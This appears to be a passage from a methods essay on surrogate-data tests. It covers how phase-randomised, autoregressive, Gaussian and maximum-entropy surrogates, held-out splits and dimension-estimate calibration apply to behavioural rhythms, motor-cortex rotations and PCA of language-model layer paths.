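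The objection about missed rhythms is serious because it means Brookshire's null results are weak evidence against rhythms. The objection about reuse is less convincing. Accuracy could easily dip and recover after a flash in the same way on every trial, and that fixed, non-rhythmic pattern would still be significant in a shuffling test.

In *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*, Harris and Beale made the autoregressive test more sensitive by fitting a separate model to each participant. They reanalysed three of the four datasets and found significant rhythms in five of 20 tests, compared with nine in the original studies. However, a reviewer pointed out that Harris and Beale simulated an unrelated pattern for each participant, so the simulations could not show how often a shared, non-rhythmic pattern would cause a false positive. The journal eLife assessed the paper's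 evidence as incomplete.

*Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets* (Xu, Badaya and colleagues, 2026) used the more sensitive test and found a rhythm in the accuracy of 34 people. The frequency of that rhythm depended on the difficulty of the task. In a second experiment with 26 people, it did not, and the rhythm was weaker and less consistent across conditions. Some rhythm in behaviour now looks plausible, but a shuffling test could not have established it.

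The question of what surrogates should share also arises in language-model studies. Different texts follow a common path through a model, so surrogates that gave each text its own random walk would differ from the real data for that reason alone.

### Surrogates that keep the cause

The right surrogate depends on the claim:

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What a clear difference can rule out |
|---|---|---|
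| Random walk with matched steps | Number and length of steps | The updates point in unrelated directions |
| Phase-randomised series | Strength of each frequency | Smoothness alone explains the result |
| Autoregressive noise | Correlation between successive values | Gradually fading similarity explains it |
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | Explained variance of every component | Linear spread alone explains it |
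| Untrained network | Architecture and input text | Architecture alone explains it |
| Maximum-entropy data | Covariances across time, units and conditions | These covariances together explain it |

A researcher can make a matched random walk by replacing each real update with one of the same length in a random direction. This walk may be too regular, because it uses all 4,096 directions equally and real updates may not. The researcher can also reverse each real update with probability one half and add them up again. This keeps every update's length and the line it lies along, but removes any consistent drift. Adding up the original updates in a random order keeps the drift and tests whether their order matters.

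Phase randomisation uses a Fourier transform to split a series into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. This preserves the strength of each frequency and the correlation between values any given distance apart. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) states the null hypothesis as a linear process with correlated values. A variant that also preserves the distribution of values extends the null hypothesis to include a fixed nonlinear distortion of such a process.

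With many coordinates, the researcher must choose between shifting them together or separately. *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables* shows that keeping the correlations between coordinates requires preserving the product X_j*(f)X_k(f) for every pair, where X_j(f) is the Fourier transform of coordinate j and the star marks a complex conjugate. Shifting the same wave by the same phase φ in every coordinate does this, because

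(e^(iφ)X_j)* (e^(iφ)X_k) = X_j*X_k

Surrogates that use the same random phases for every coordinate keep the covariance matrix unchanged, so they have exactly the same explained variance as the real data. A test of explained variance needs separate random phases for each coordinate. The resulting surrogates are as smooth as the data, but their coordinates share no signal, so they are a suitable comparison when testing for phantom oscillations.

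Fourier methods also treat the series as one period of a repeating signal. *Constrained randomization of time series data* states that a mismatch between the end and the beginning introduces false high frequencies. This mismatch is large when a path drifts. One remedy is to randomise the updates and then sum them. Because the zero-frequency term does not change, the surrogate path still begins and ends where the real one does.

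Climate scientists have a version of the autoregressive test for PCA. Singular spectrum analysis slides a window along a single series, stacks the windowed pieces as rows and runs PCA on them. The resulting components come in sine-cosine pairs even when the series is drifting noise. In the 1990s, Myles Allen and Leonard Smith developed Monte Carlo singular spectrum analysis, which compares the data's variance along each component with the variance of many simulated autoregressive series along the same axis. They warned that using axes fitted to the data biases this comparison in the data's favour, and that using axes derived from the noise model avoids the bias. The equivalent precaution when testing a layer path is to run PCA separately on each surrogate.

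Gaussian surrogates are most useful for dimension estimates. If a nearest-neighbour method gives the same estimate for activations and for surrogates with the same covariance, the estimate is not evidence of structure beyond linear spread. This comparison would directly test Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion about the hump across layers. But drawing the surrogates from an estimated covariance applies the sampling bias twice. With a thousand samples, the bias lowers a participation ratio of 4,096 to 804 in the activations, and would lower it again to about 446 in the surrogates. A researcher could then wrongly conclude from the difference that Gaussian activations were not Gaussian.

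Surrogates that match the sample's properties exactly avoid this problem. *Surrogate time series* calls them constrained realisations and recommends them over output from a fitted model, whose properties scatter around those of the data. For a cloud of activations, the researcher can mix the centred rows using a random rotation that keeps their mean at zero. This preserves the covariance exactly but breaks up clusters and curves.

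Untrained networks answer a narrower question, which is whether training matters, as it did for the paths through GPT-2.

### Maximum-entropy surrogates and motor cortex

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a more demanding test for neural recordings in 2017. Simple features, such as smoothness over time or neurons with similar responses, could produce apparent population structure. Their method therefore treats the data as a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions, and measures the averages and covariances along each side. It then draws surrogates from the most random distribution that matches these measurements (the maximum-entropy distribution).

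Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) tested the rotations that Churchland and colleagues had reported in monkey motor cortex. They compared the recordings with surrogates, which were random datasets with the same means and covariances across time, neurons and conditions. The rotations were stronger in the recordings than in the surrogates, so smoothness and correlated responses could not fully explain them.

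This answers one criticism of the rotations but not Lebedev's. The surrogates keep the covariances across neurons and across times, but not the link between particular neurons and particular times. A population that fires in a consistent order has such a link, so it could also show stronger rotations than the surrogates. The test therefore cannot distinguish a firing sequence from a circuit that generates movement through its own dynamics.

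*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used the same method with 1,000 surrogates and found that dynamics that were significant in the full population lost significance when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. They therefore compared muscles with equally small groups of neurons. A non-significant result from a few attention heads could likewise be due to the small number of heads.

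For a language model, the three sides of the table could be layers, coordinates and texts. Because the surrogates would keep the typical similarity between layers, they would also keep most of the arch. They would therefore be a poor test of the arch itself, but a good test of claims about structure beyond it.

### Checks that need no surrogate

Moore and Ahmed fitted the principal components to the first half of a path and projected the second half onto them. This test distinguishes a random walk from steady drift and from a real reversal. For example, if a random walk takes 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and PC1 is fitted to the first 500, the walk moves about 20 step lengths along PC1 during those 500 steps. The later steps are almost perpendicular to PC1, so the walk typically moves only about 0.2 step lengths along it in the second half and appears to stall. A path with steady drift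 would continue in the same direction, and a path that really reversed would come back.

A held-out test must split the checkpoints by time, with the components fitted to one period of training and tested on another. If the researcher instead fits them to odd-numbered checkpoints and projects the even-numbered ones, the artifact will still appear, because each held-out point lies between two points used for the fit. Holding out texts does not help either if all the texts share the same training updates.

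Researchers can test a turning point in a layer path by changing the spacing of the layers they include, as they can with the points in a training run. In a random walk with one point for each of 32 layers, PC2 turns between layers 16 and 17. Keeping the first 16 layers and only every fourth layer after that moves the turn to between layers 13 and 14.

Structure in a PCA plot can be checked against distances and angles measured in the full space. For example, if a path really returns towards its starting point, its distance from the start must fall. It also helps if the structure agrees with a quantity measured independently, as it did with out-of-distribution loss for the regression transformers.

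### Checking a dimension estimate

A researcher can check a dimension estimate in four steps:

1. Plot the estimate against sample size N, using random subsets, and against neighbourhood scale k. Then increase N and k together to separate random error from the effect of neighbourhood size. If the estimate keeps changing, no single value describes the data.
2. Run the same estimator, with the same N and k, on synthetic data of known dimension. With 10,000 points, for example, a rise from 34 to 56 in the TwoNN estimate could mean a rise from 50 to 100 in the true dimension. Because real activations are not uniform balls, the calibration should include Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, curved surfaces and added noise.
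3. Match the groups for length, final token and number of texts per token. Shuffling is appropriate here if the texts come in matched pairs, because the claim is that the labels matter. The researcher swaps labels at random within pairs and recalculates the difference each time.
4. Report the range of estimates across reasonable choices of N and k, along with the dimensions that gave similar values in the calibration.

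The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, does not give valid error bars for the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension. About 63% of the drawn points will have an exact copy elsewhere in the sample, so their nearest neighbour is at distance zero, which pushes the estimate toward zero. Drawing random subsets without replacement avoids this problem.

### A 32-layer path, worked through

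Suppose a researcher records one text's activation after each of 32 layers and finds that the first two components explain 85% of the variance. The researcher then generates 999 random walks with equal steps in 4,096 dimensions. In almost all of them, the first two components explain between 75% and 77% of the variance. The p-value is 0.001.

This rules out one specific model, in which the updates are equal in length, unrelated and spread over thousands of directions. Several other simple paths would also give 85%:

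| Path | What the updates look like in the full space |
|---|---|
| Random walk with a steady push a fifth as long as a typical step | Any two updates have an average cosine of about 0.04 |
| Random walk with one large jump halfway | One update is about five times as long as the others |
| Random walk with momentum | Neighbouring updates have a cosine of nearly 0.6, which fades with separation |
| Random walk confined to about 20 directions | Cosines scatter around zero by about 0.2 |

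The last of these would reach 85% only occasionally, because its share varies by about five percentage points from one walk to another. Gradual growth in step size has less effect, raising the share only to about 78% even if the steps grow tenfold from the first layer to the last.

Explained variance cannot distinguish these paths, so the test uses the cosines between updates. If the 31 updates were unrelated, the average cosine over their 465 pairs would typically be within 0.001 of zero, so even an average of 0.04 would stand out. The researcher should also plot the update lengths and check whether the cosines depend on how far apart the updates are.

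Suppose the updates have similar lengths and the average cosine between them is 0.04 at every separation. The researcher then adds a matching shared direction to the random walks, and the new surrogates also average about 85% explained variance. The shared direction therefore accounts for the extra explained variance. It is a real property of the updates, but it might just be a constant vector that the model adds to every text. Subtracting the average update over many texts would test that.

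PC2 still turns halfway along a path with drift, but this does not support a claim that processing reverses there. A researcher can test for a reversal by adding up the updates in each half of the path and computing the cosine between the two sums. The cosine would be close to zero for an ordinary random walk and negative if the second half undid the first. With the steady drift in this example, it would be about 0.38, so the second half tends to continue in the direction of the first.
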